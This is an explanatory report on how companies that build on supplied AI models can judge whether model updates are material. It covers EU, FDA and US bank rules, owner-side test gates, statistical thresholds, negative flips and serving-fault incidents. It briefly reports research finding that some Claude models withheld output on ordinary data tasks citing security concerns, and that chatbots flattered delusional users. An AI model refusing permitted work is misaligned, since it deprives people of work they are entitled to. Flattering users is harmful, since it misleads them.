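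The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of substantial modification, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, resembles the one in the AI Act but applies whether or not the change was foreseen. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or modifies the purpose that the manufacturer assessed. Foresight does matter under the guidance, however. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft version told manufacturers to consider whether an update brings new or increased security risks, such as a new route of attack or a greater likelihood of a known attack, and whether the original risk assessment addressed them. In the final version, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it, the classification depends on whether the update changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its risk profile or affects compliance.

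This test is more useful for supplied models than the one in the AI Act. An update that the manufacturer did not foresee could still pass if the original assessment covered every risk the update brings.

The manufacturer can't avoid assessing a larger change by releasing it with a security fix, though. Under a recital to the law, reproduced by Springlex (2024), it doesn't matter whether a new feature arrives separately or with a security update. An AI supplier can likewise release better resistance to hidden instructions together with a new way of choosing tools. An owner who adopted the recital's principle would assess the change in tool use separately.

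Orrick adds that manufacturers must keep their risk assessments and documentation current even when an update isn't substantial. They also have to review whether their tests still fit the threats, because repeating the same tests at intervals isn't enough. As under the Blue Guide, they don't have to repeat tests of anything a modification doesn't affect.

The Cyber Resilience Act will seldom apply to a supplied model. It covers software that users download, install or otherwise operate on their own systems, and Orrick notes that software which runs remotely regularly falls outside it. The recruitment company's model runs on the supplier's machines, but the company can still borrow the method of comparing an update with a list of risks it has already assessed.

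#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

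Unlike the recruitment company, the manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that its limits are sensible before using them. But this kind of plan suits changes the manufacturer controls, such as retraining its own model on more scans. A supplier's next general-purpose model is hard to describe before it exists, and a plan to adopt whatever the supplier releases would probably be too vague. A plan might still cover a move to a specific version the supplier has already announced.

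The EU's guidance on software changes in medical devices, MDCG 2020-3, instead helps manufacturers decide whether a particular change is significant. It covers devices still sold under certificates from older EU directives. CERRE recommends it as a model for the AI Act because it combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes. With this approach, a manufacturer would classify an unplanned update only when it arrived. A flowchart of this kind also works only if the manufacturer knows what changed, which the owner of a supplied model often doesn't.

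#### Bank models in the United States

The US bank guidance of April 2026 leaves much more to the bank. The Federal Reserve's letter introducing it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, emphasises an approach based on risk and on each bank's size and complexity. The guidance has only a general principle on changes, which is that the timing, nature and frequency of validation vary with several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. It contains no procedure for approving future changes in advance, but it doesn't prevent a bank from setting its own limits.

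Its section on vendors is relevant to an owner who depends on a supplier. The Federal Reserve and the two other agencies accept that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methods. They still expect sound practice to include validating the product, understanding its design and performance, and monitoring whether it remains fit for its purpose.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks must choose suitable controls for most supplied models under their general risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that these tools are still subject to supervision. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI but had not done so as of July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA.

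| Regime | Basis for judging an update | Could an unplanned supplier update qualify in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the provider foresaw the change, and whether it affects compliance or purpose | Possibly, if the first assessment set tested limits for successor models |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Whether the update changes the purpose, the security risks or compliance | In effect yes, if it adds no risk beyond those already assessed |
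| FDA change control plans | Whether the change follows the authorised plan | Probably not, unless the plan describes it specifically |
| MDCG 2020-3 | Whether the change is significant, using a flowchart and examples | No, the manufacturer judges the change when it comes |
| US bank guidance | The bank's own judgement of the model's risk and the scope of the change | No formal route, and generative AI is outside the guidance |

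None of these regimes gives an owner firm permission to accept every update a supplier sends. The most defensible plan for a supplied model combines parts of several of them: limits on results the owner can measure, a list of risks already assessed, and a rule that an update goes back for assessment if its results fall outside the limits or it raises a risk not on the list.

### Limits that are too broad

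Providers often set the limits themselves, and they benefit from generous ones. In recruitment, no independent body has to approve the provider's assessment before launch. A provider whose system is right 90% of the time could promise only 70%, and almost no update would fall outside the limits. An authority might object later, but by then the system could have screened thousands of people.

A sensible rule is to set each limit at a level the owner would approve in a new system. If the recruitment company would refuse to launch an assistant that left out qualifications in 30% of summaries, it can't defend a limit that allows an update to do so. The owner can also test the limit by running an older, weaker model, or by removing facts from summaries, to see whether recruiters notice. The results would be evidence about the edge of the range as well as the version the company launched.

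The same error rate can still cover different kinds of error. Suppose 4% of the old version's summaries were incomplete, nearly always because they left out a minor certificate. The new version's summaries are also incomplete 4% of the time, but the missing item is usually a nursing licence. The assistant is within its limit but has become much worse for the hospital that is hiring. The company had accepted a 4% rate of mostly minor omissions. It could set a separate limit for licences, but only if it thought of them beforehand.

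Limits also cover only the parts of a system that somebody chose to measure. In CERRE's hospital example, the update to the system that scores surgical risk was within a plan declared in advance, and on its own it was probably not a substantial modification. The ward alarms that used the system's scores could still get worse, because nobody had set limits for the combination. The hospital would also have needed a limit on the alarms, such as how late they may come.

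An owner can reduce this danger by listing changes that fall outside the plan whatever the scores. For the recruitment assistant, these would include any use of the ranking tool that a recruiter didn't ask for and any evaluation of a candidate in a summary. Such a list protects only against dangers the owner can name. The most serious weakness of the approach is that an update will still pass if it changes something the owner never thought to measure.

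### Small updates that add up

A series of minor updates can also take a system far from the version that the owner assessed. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider requiring a periodic reassessment of whether several small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It wants the Commission to weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

CERRE doesn't specify how to measure the accumulated change. The simplest method is to compare every new version with the last one that the owner fully assessed, rather than with the one it replaces. Suppose the recruitment company assessed a version that produced complete summaries in 96% of tests, and allows a drop of at most two percentage points. Four updates follow, and the test set is large enough that chance has little effect on the results.

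| Version | Complete summaries | Change from previous version | Change from assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 96.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 94.8% | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Update 2 | 93.7% | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Update 3 | 92.5% | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| Update 4 | 91.4% | −1.1 | −4.6 |

If the company compares each version with the previous one, all four updates pass, even though the share of incomplete summaries rises from 4% to 8.6% over the series. The company would stop at the second update if it compared each version with the assessed one instead.

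To make that comparison, the company has to keep the test inputs, the old version's outputs and the scores, because nobody will be able to run the old version once the supplier retires it. The company also needs a fixed minimum score. Otherwise it could reassess at 93.7%, accept that figure as the new baseline, allow another two-point drop, and after a few rounds approve a system it would have rejected at the start.

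A company still needs periodic reassessments even if it compares each update's scores with those of the assessed version. Several measures can each decline slightly and stay within their limits while the system as a whole becomes noticeably worse. For example, summaries might become slightly less complete and slightly less even between men and women, while recruiters, who have seen few mistakes, have stopped reading the full applications. The scores would show small changes in the summaries. The company would discover the change in recruiters' habits only by checking how people use the assistant, which an automatic comparison after each update doesn't do.

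## The view that the system owner's own tests should decide

On a third view, the owner should judge whether an update is material by testing the system against the owner's own requirements, because version numbers and supplier announcements can't settle the question. The recruitment company's limits have no effect until somebody measures the assistant against them. If the company does this only when the supplier announces a new version, the supplier in effect decides which changes get tested.

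Version numbers are poor predictors of any particular behaviour. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Claude models keep the tests that programmers write inside code. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the tests in Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Among the smaller models, Haiku 3 kept every Python test, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A team that relied on the Rust tests could have moved from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 without noticing a difference, but the smaller version change from 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the behaviour.

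Announcements have a different weakness because the supplier writes them for all its customers at once. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 reads images and told developers that they didn't need to do anything. That was probably true for most of them, but if a company feeds scanned application forms to the model, the fix might change which details reach the recruiter. When OpenAI fixed an image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but it didn't change the model names either time.

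Owners can also receive new models through a service such as Microsoft's model router, which picks a model for each request. According to InfoQ (2026), a refresh of the router added two models and removed four, and customers on the default settings got the change without deploying anything or seeing a new version number. Customers can avoid this by restricting the router to models they have chosen.

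### Written requirements, grouped tests and a gate

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, turn this view into a three-part procedure. First, the owner writes down how the model must behave, with a numerical threshold for each requirement. The paper calls this a "production contract", although the supplier doesn't sign it. The owner then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares each score with its threshold and, if there is a breach, blocks the update until someone has reviewed the breach.

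Their example is an assistant that writes code for the server side of an application:

| Group of tests | What the tests check | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Database code | Whether the generated code passes its test cases | More than 95%, plus some mandatory tests |
| Structured output | Whether the output is valid JSON, a text format that other programs read | 100% |
| Security | Whether the code passes a standard security audit | No violations |

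If an update raised the first score from 96% to 99% and lowered the second from 100% to 97%, the average would stay at 98%, but the gate would still stop the update.

The format threshold is strict because a program usually can't read JSON with even a small syntax error. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found more formatting mistakes in GPT-4's code in June 2023 than in March. Chishti and colleagues report that, by their measure, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. A person could have repaired much of that code in seconds, but an automated system would have stopped working.

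The owner doesn't have to refuse the update after a breach. It can rewrite its instructions to the model, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, and then test again. The groups would also show the recruitment company whether to reconsider its assurance or its classification.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method with 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and authentication functions stayed stable, but the JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed list-processing tasks.

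One result supports owner-side tests particularly well. When a prompt lacked some of the data it needed, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns. That change might help an owner who prefers an empty record to an invented one but harm an owner whose software crashes on empty records, so no supplier could correctly describe it as an improvement for both.

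The trial is weak evidence about updates, though. Only some of its comparisons were between successive versions of the same model, while others were between small and large models. The researchers worked by hand on Claude's website, which doesn't show the exact model version and may add instructions that a developer's system doesn't use. They call the trial exploratory, and it shows only that the method can find problems.

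They also report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance could explain it just as well. If the model made that mistake one time in five, it would still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. They also saw other prompts pass in one run and fail in another when repeated unchanged.

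### How many tests a threshold needs

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and left open how to set them properly, which is partly a matter of ordinary statistics. Suppose the old version of the recruitment assistant writes complete summaries 96% of the time, and the company blocks any version that scores below 94%. The table shows how often this gate would make a mistake, assuming the tests are independent.

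| Number of test summaries | Gate blocks a version that is still at 96% | Gate passes a version that has dropped to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 30% |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% | About 1% |

With 100 summaries, the company would let through a version with twice as many incomplete summaries nearly a third of the time. It would also waste effort on about one harmless update in nine.

A threshold of zero failures, such as "no security violations", can be even more misleading, because it is demanding only if the owner runs the test many times. After five clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, the owner needs about 300 clean runs.

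Owners have been able to make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, but suppliers are removing this option. OpenAI doesn't accept custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the version of its developer interface dated 21 October 2026. Owners who can't adjust the temperature have to repeat their tests to allow for randomness.

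System owners also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues did something close to this in their 2023 study, where repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If 5% of answers differ after an update, the difference may therefore be ordinary variation.

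### Choosing what to test

If each requirement needs hundreds of runs, the owner can't test everything. One way to choose is to start from the possible harms. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists six kinds of risk:

- factual errors and omissions
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- leaks of private or confidential data
- bias
- instability when the model or its surroundings change
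- deliberate misuse

Each category gets its own tests, such as questions with known answers for factual errors and hostile prompts for misuse. Zhou drew the list from earlier research and work on a help assistant in clinical research software. An owner can't tell from the list how many regressions it would catch, but it helps them avoid forgetting a whole category. For the recruitment assistant, the company would most easily miss out-of-scope advice. This category includes a remark that a candidate is a "strong fit", even if the remark is accurate.

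*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the testing an owner has to do after a change. The method divides a test set into groups of similar cases, called slices, that the old version either mostly passed or mostly failed. The owner runs a few cases from each slice on the new version. The software then compares the agent's new logs with the old ones and ranks the slices so that the owner can first test those that have probably got worse.

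It takes several measurements from the logs. For one of them, the researchers number the stages of fixing a software fault in order, from setting up to submitting the fix. They then average the size of the jump from each turn to the next:

average movement = sum of |S(t) − S(t−1)| / (T − 1)

Here S(t) is the stage number at turn t, and T is the number of turns. An agent that never leaves stage 2 scores 0, and one that keeps switching between stages 2 and 4 scores 2. Muse and colleagues expect successful runs to have moderate scores, because the agent moves forward without getting stuck or jumping around. An owner can use the score to notice that an agent is working differently before its final results have clearly declined.

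The ranking was better than a random order at finding regressed slices on every dataset and at every testing budget. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, and the team tested the method only on software repair. Another measurement requires a known correct fix for comparison, so the recruitment company would have to write reference summaries to measure something similar.

Slices also come from what the old version did, so if that version never ranked candidates unasked, there may be no slice for that behaviour. The company should therefore keep a small set of tests for forbidden behaviour and run all of them after every update, regardless of how they rank.

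### The case for relying on the supplier

The obvious objection is that only the supplier knows what it changed, so the customer has to guess. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and announced its fix for the image fault three days later. A customer who tested the models with images in those three days could have seen disappointing results, with no way to tell whether the fault or a model's limited ability caused them.

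Suppliers also test on a scale that few customers can match. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company ordinarily tests changes to how it runs its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. For major new models, the large suppliers also publish system cards, long documents that describe the model's abilities and its safety tests. A recruitment company couldn't sensibly repeat some of these tests, such as whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

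But those tests cover the model, while the owner's requirements are for a system that uses it. Scale doesn't guarantee that the supplier will notice a problem, either. In the 2025 incident described in the post-mortem, Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal tests had found no regressions, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited how much the model wrote. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

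It makes sense for owners to rely on the supplier to assess dangerous capabilities and explain what changed, but to judge for themselves whether their own requirements are still met. Owners can add tests based on the supplier's description, but they shouldn't drop a test unless the description covers the requirement being tested, which a general statement about better performance almost never does.

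### What suppliers disclose and promise

Suppliers disclose changes most often through release notes, which are usually brief. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that changes to its serving software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, and that the model and its weights were unchanged. The announcement doesn't establish whether the faster service produces the same answers.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is more open about what pinning does not cover. The software that routes requests, the safety filters and the method for choosing each word can all change while the model name stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, the most likely cause is a change in infrastructure.

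OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. But the only snapshot it lists is the undated name "gpt-6-astra", so the customer has no dated version to choose. OpenAI's September fix for the image fault also applied to two related models under undated names, which suggests that using such a name doesn't keep everything around the model unchanged.

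Cloud platforms add their own update settings. Google offers a Gemini alias that automatically moves to each new stable model. Microsoft lets customers choose from three policies for standard deployments: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or don't upgrade automatically. Under the last policy, the system stops working when Microsoft retires the model. Microsoft upgrades retiring models region by region, so a company with systems in two regions could briefly run different versions under the same policy.

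Suppliers make their firmest promises about retiring models, but the notice they give varies widely. The shortest notice period in the table is from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other developers' models.

| Company | Normal minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, possibly two weeks for previews |
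| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Microsoft | 30 days before it forces an upgrade of a preview model |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days |

Even a supplier that publishes a minimum notice period may give less. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but its retirement table lists no reason. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained about the missing notice.

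Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates, so a customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to check Amazon's schedule. Anthropic also advises customers on any cloud platform to look up their dates rather than rely on an email.

Owners should keep their tests outside the supplier's platform. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another tool. An owner who hadn't exported its tests could lose both the record of how the old version behaved and the means of testing the new one.

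### What the law and contracts add

Article 25(4) of the AI Act entitles the provider of a high-risk system to a written agreement with its supplier, but it doesn't mention notice of updates or a chance to test them before release. A provider can argue that both are necessary because it can't vouch for the accuracy of a system whose model changes without its knowledge, but it would have to persuade the supplier in negotiation.

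Article 53 covers more owners. It requires the makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, whether or not the resulting system is high-risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories promise to update the documentation when the facts in it change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep earlier editions for ten years after the model's release. They also promise to answer necessary requests for more information from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days.

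The recruitment company could use this even while it treats its assistant as exempt. But the documentation mostly covers matters such as the model's purpose, the inputs it accepts and how to integrate it. A supplier could keep all of that accurate without mentioning that the new version calls tools more readily, and the Code doesn't require suppliers to warn customers before an update.

An owner with enough bargaining power should use its contract to secure notice of changes to serving software, filters and default settings as well as new weights. It should also ask for early access to new versions and a period when both the old and new versions are available. After a fault, it needs the dates and the affected models so that it can find decisions that may have gone wrong. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its retirement.

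The recruitment company will probably have to accept standard terms. With little effort, it can still pin the model version, set the reasoning effort explicitly, turn off automatic upgrades and restrict any router to models it has tested. But neither these settings nor the best contract can make a supplier report a fault it hasn't discovered.

### When notice fails

Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem describes the clearest case. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults began around 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software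 discard the most probable next word.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it published the explanation five days later. The attribution is unusually reliable because Anthropic traced each fault in its own systems. These were serving faults, so the incident isn't evidence that Anthropic secretly replaced the weights.

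It also shows a limit of the owner's tests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a set of 100 tests has about a 45% chance of missing the problem. The real chance could have been higher, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too, while other users saw no problem. An owner needs to monitor real use as well as run tests.

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 came from the software around the model. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort and told users in the product. Later that month it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users reported forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. These changes didn't affect owners who called the model directly through Anthropic's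 developer interface, but they could affect those who had built on its Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents.

Outside researchers have a harder time finding the cause. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders counted helpful reactions, such as disagreeing, and harmful ones, such as flattery. In October 2025 the team tested the model then offered as "gpt-5-chat-latest" and compared the results with an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. Harmful reactions were about ten times as common as helpful ones in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

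The change was an improvement and is probably real. The corresponding GPT-4o alias gave similar results in both months, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. But Kaplan points out that the supplier can redirect "gpt-5-chat-latest" to a new version at any time. The result therefore shows how much can change behind an alias, but doesn't show that a pinned version changed. The team also accessed the model through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and can't say whether the cause was new weights, new instructions or something else.

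Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between ChatGPT's website and the developer interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a similar difference for xAI's Grok 4. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, the website version's average score for a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science rose from 33 to 71, while the average through the developer interface stayed at about 25. An owner should therefore test through the same route its system uses, and shouldn't take complaints about a chatbot as evidence that its own system has changed.

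A change in results from a dated model version would seem to offer the best evidence of a silent update. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. An agent tried different ways of answering, the judge compared the answers, and the agent gradually favoured the ways that won. Liu scored how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to image tasks, with 0 meaning not at all and anything above about 0.5 counting as substantial. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same procedure and model name.

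Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but the study's own data suggest others. Liu had reached the model through one reseller. On 27 June, five runs on the same dated version through another averaged 1.25, so the effect hadn't disappeared from the model for good. A result of exactly zero in every run is also suspicious, because the calculation would give zero if the program had never received the judge's verdicts. Liu treated zeros in a different GPT-4o measurement as an artefact of the data and excluded them.

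The recruitment company could make the same mistake if it buys its model through an intermediary. When a score drops sharply, it should first read the raw replies to check that the model answered at all, then rerun a few tests directly with the supplier. If the direct results are normal, the fault probably lies with the intermediary. The company would still have to deal with the fault before relying on the assistant again, because its recruiters receive the intermediary's output.

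## Does a higher average score show that an update is safe?

Suppose the recruitment company tests a new version on its own questions and the average score goes up. The update may still leave some applicants worse off, because an average combines gains with losses.

### Gains and losses behind one number

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that sorts a photo collection. Even if a new version makes fewer mistakes overall, every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backwards.

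Each flip changes the number of correct answers by one, so:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of cases

The recruitment company has 1,000 test questions about whether an applicant holds a qualification the job requires. The old version answers 900 correctly and the new version 930.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
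| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

If an updated model passes 70 of 1,000 test tasks that the old version failed, but fails 40 that the old version passed, its average score rises by three percentage points. The rise would be the same with 30 gains and no losses, or with 100 gains and 70 losses.

In this test, 100 of the questions concern applicants with foreign qualifications. The new version answers 71 of these correctly, down from 95, and 859 of the other 900, up from 805. The old version's error rate was lower on the foreign-qualification questions (5%) than on the rest (about 11%), but the new version's is higher (29%, compared with about 5%).

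Whether the update helps overall therefore depends on how many applicants trained abroad. Accuracy falls 24 points on foreign qualifications and rises six points on the others, so the update lowers overall accuracy if more than a fifth of applicants trained abroad. At a hospital where half of them did, accuracy would fall from about 92% to 83%.

The company could find this out by scoring the group separately. It could also read the 40 negative flips, since at least 24 of them must concern foreign qualifications.

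### Separating real flips from random variation

Some of the 110 flips may be ordinary variation between runs. To estimate how many, the company can run the old version again on the same 1,000 questions as a null test. If 14 right answers turn wrong and 15 wrong ones turn right, random variation accounts for about 14 of the 40 losses, and the update probably caused most of the rest. If the null test instead produced 38 losses, the company would have little reason to blame the update. The company should also run the new version twice, in case its answers vary more between runs.

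Results vary between runs much more for some models than for others. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a second run changed none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 294 results but 32 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's (10.9%). So 110 flips in 1,000 questions would be strong evidence that Gemini had changed, but ordinary for DeepSeek. Even with DeepSeek, the losses would be unlikely to be concentrated among foreign qualifications by chance.

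Repeating a test only within a short period can understate how much scores vary, so spreading the repeats over several days would help. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports retests of two apparent gaps between Claude versions about a day after the first round, and only one gap held. Claude Opus 5's score fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, although the prompts and the reported model name were the same. The retest couldn't show whether the service had changed or the earlier runs had been too few.

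#### Whether gains and losses could be chance

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a standard calculation for paired results, McNemar's test. It ignores the cases where both results agree and checks whether the others lean to one side more than chance would explain:

statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 70 gains and 40 losses it is 7.6, so the overall improvement is probably real. In the foreign group, losses exceed gains by 24, and there can be at most five gains because the old version made only five mistakes. The statistic is therefore at least 15.6, which would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. If the company had searched 100 groups for the worst one, it would need a much higher cut-off, but the statistic for this drop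 would still exceed it.

#### Which flips are real

A null test estimates how many losses come from chance, but not which ones. To identify them, the company has to ask each question several times. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Beyond the Mean*, using a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. Two pairs of small open models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3) answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. For every question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of correct answers by the typical measurement error, and counted the change as real if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

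Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points. The model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, while the other 72% showed no reliable change. The cut-off for a reliable change may be too lenient for questions that a model gets right about half the time, but most of the changes were far larger than it required. On half of the changed questions, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 90 percentage points. Qwen 3 got worse at law and Llama 3.1 at physics, although both averages went up.

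Cacioli adds that randomly swapping the version labels could also have produced 254 losses. Swapping the labels on a question only turns a gain into a loss, or the reverse, so the total number of changes stays at 560. The check can therefore test whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether the 560 changes are noise.

Cacioli also compared the repeated answers for the Llama pair with a single run of each version. Of the 329 flips in the single runs, 83 were noise. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model's behaviour had reliably changed. A company that asks each question only once will get some false alarms and overlook many real changes.

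Some changes never appear as flips. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measured how a question-answering agent's answers changed when its document collection changed, after subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs. In one set of 400 questions, 40 got a consistently different answer. For 35 of those, a strict comparison with the reference answer marked every reply wrong both before and after the change. The recruitment assistant could likewise switch from calling an unfamiliar licence "unclear" to calling it "missing". Both answers are wrong, but a recruiter is more likely to reject the applicant after the second.

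### What researchers found in real updates

Negative flips can occur even when the new model is as accurate as the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of all images. They also trained a new model to stay close to its predecessor's outputs where the predecessor was right, which cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

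In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. According to Cacioli, *MUSCLE* (2024) proposed an add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40%. Such methods mainly help suppliers, because an owner that rents a closed model can't retrain it.

#### Five updates within model families

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models on six sets of questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. These are some of their results:

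| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old version's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Simple maths (GSM8K) | +9.2 points | 45 of 1,075 (4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder maths (MATH) | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |

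The first two rows show the same update with nearly the same average gain, but the share of correct answers lost is more than six times as high in the first row.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The old Qwen model got only a third of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model that guesses correctly once may not do so again. Each model also answered each question only once, so the study has no null test to show how many answers change without an update. This makes the percentages a poor guide to how much ability an update destroys, and they may not apply to larger commercial models.

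Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a signal that takes little compute could predict which answers an update would break. They tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much its probabilities differed from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple choice and simple maths. On programming and harder maths, comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often, but not for every update.

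Confidence also predicted negative flips much less well without an answer key. Among multiple-choice questions that the old version had got right, it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random unaffected answer 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The lower range applies to owners in live use, because they don't know which of the old version's answers were correct. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internals, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. For now, owners have to run both versions on questions with known answers.

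#### Relevance grading in both directions

Yu and colleagues also measured the effect of returning to an older model. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the grades, while moving back lost 21.8%. The grades lost by moving back are those gained by the update, so the update's net gain was 15.1 points, which is consistent with the rise in accuracy on the two test sets.

The arithmetic also shows that both percentages are shares of all grades, although the paper describes the second as a share of the newer model's correct grades. The difference is large because Llama 3 was right less than a quarter of the time. As a share of Llama 3's correct grades, the loss is about 29%. An owner who compares studies has to check which of the two rates each study reports.

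Small updates sometimes preserved far more grades. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of them with the simpler of the two grading methods. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini model three times to check for random variation, and the average barely changed. But this doesn't show that the individual grades were stable, because gains and losses between runs can cancel out.

They also had a model compare the written reasoning behind the Gemini losses. With the simpler method, it attributed nearly a third of them to a newer version letting one keyword or requirement outweigh everything else. This could explain the recruitment company's result, because an assistant that looks for the exact name of a German nursing licence may overlook its Filipino equivalent.

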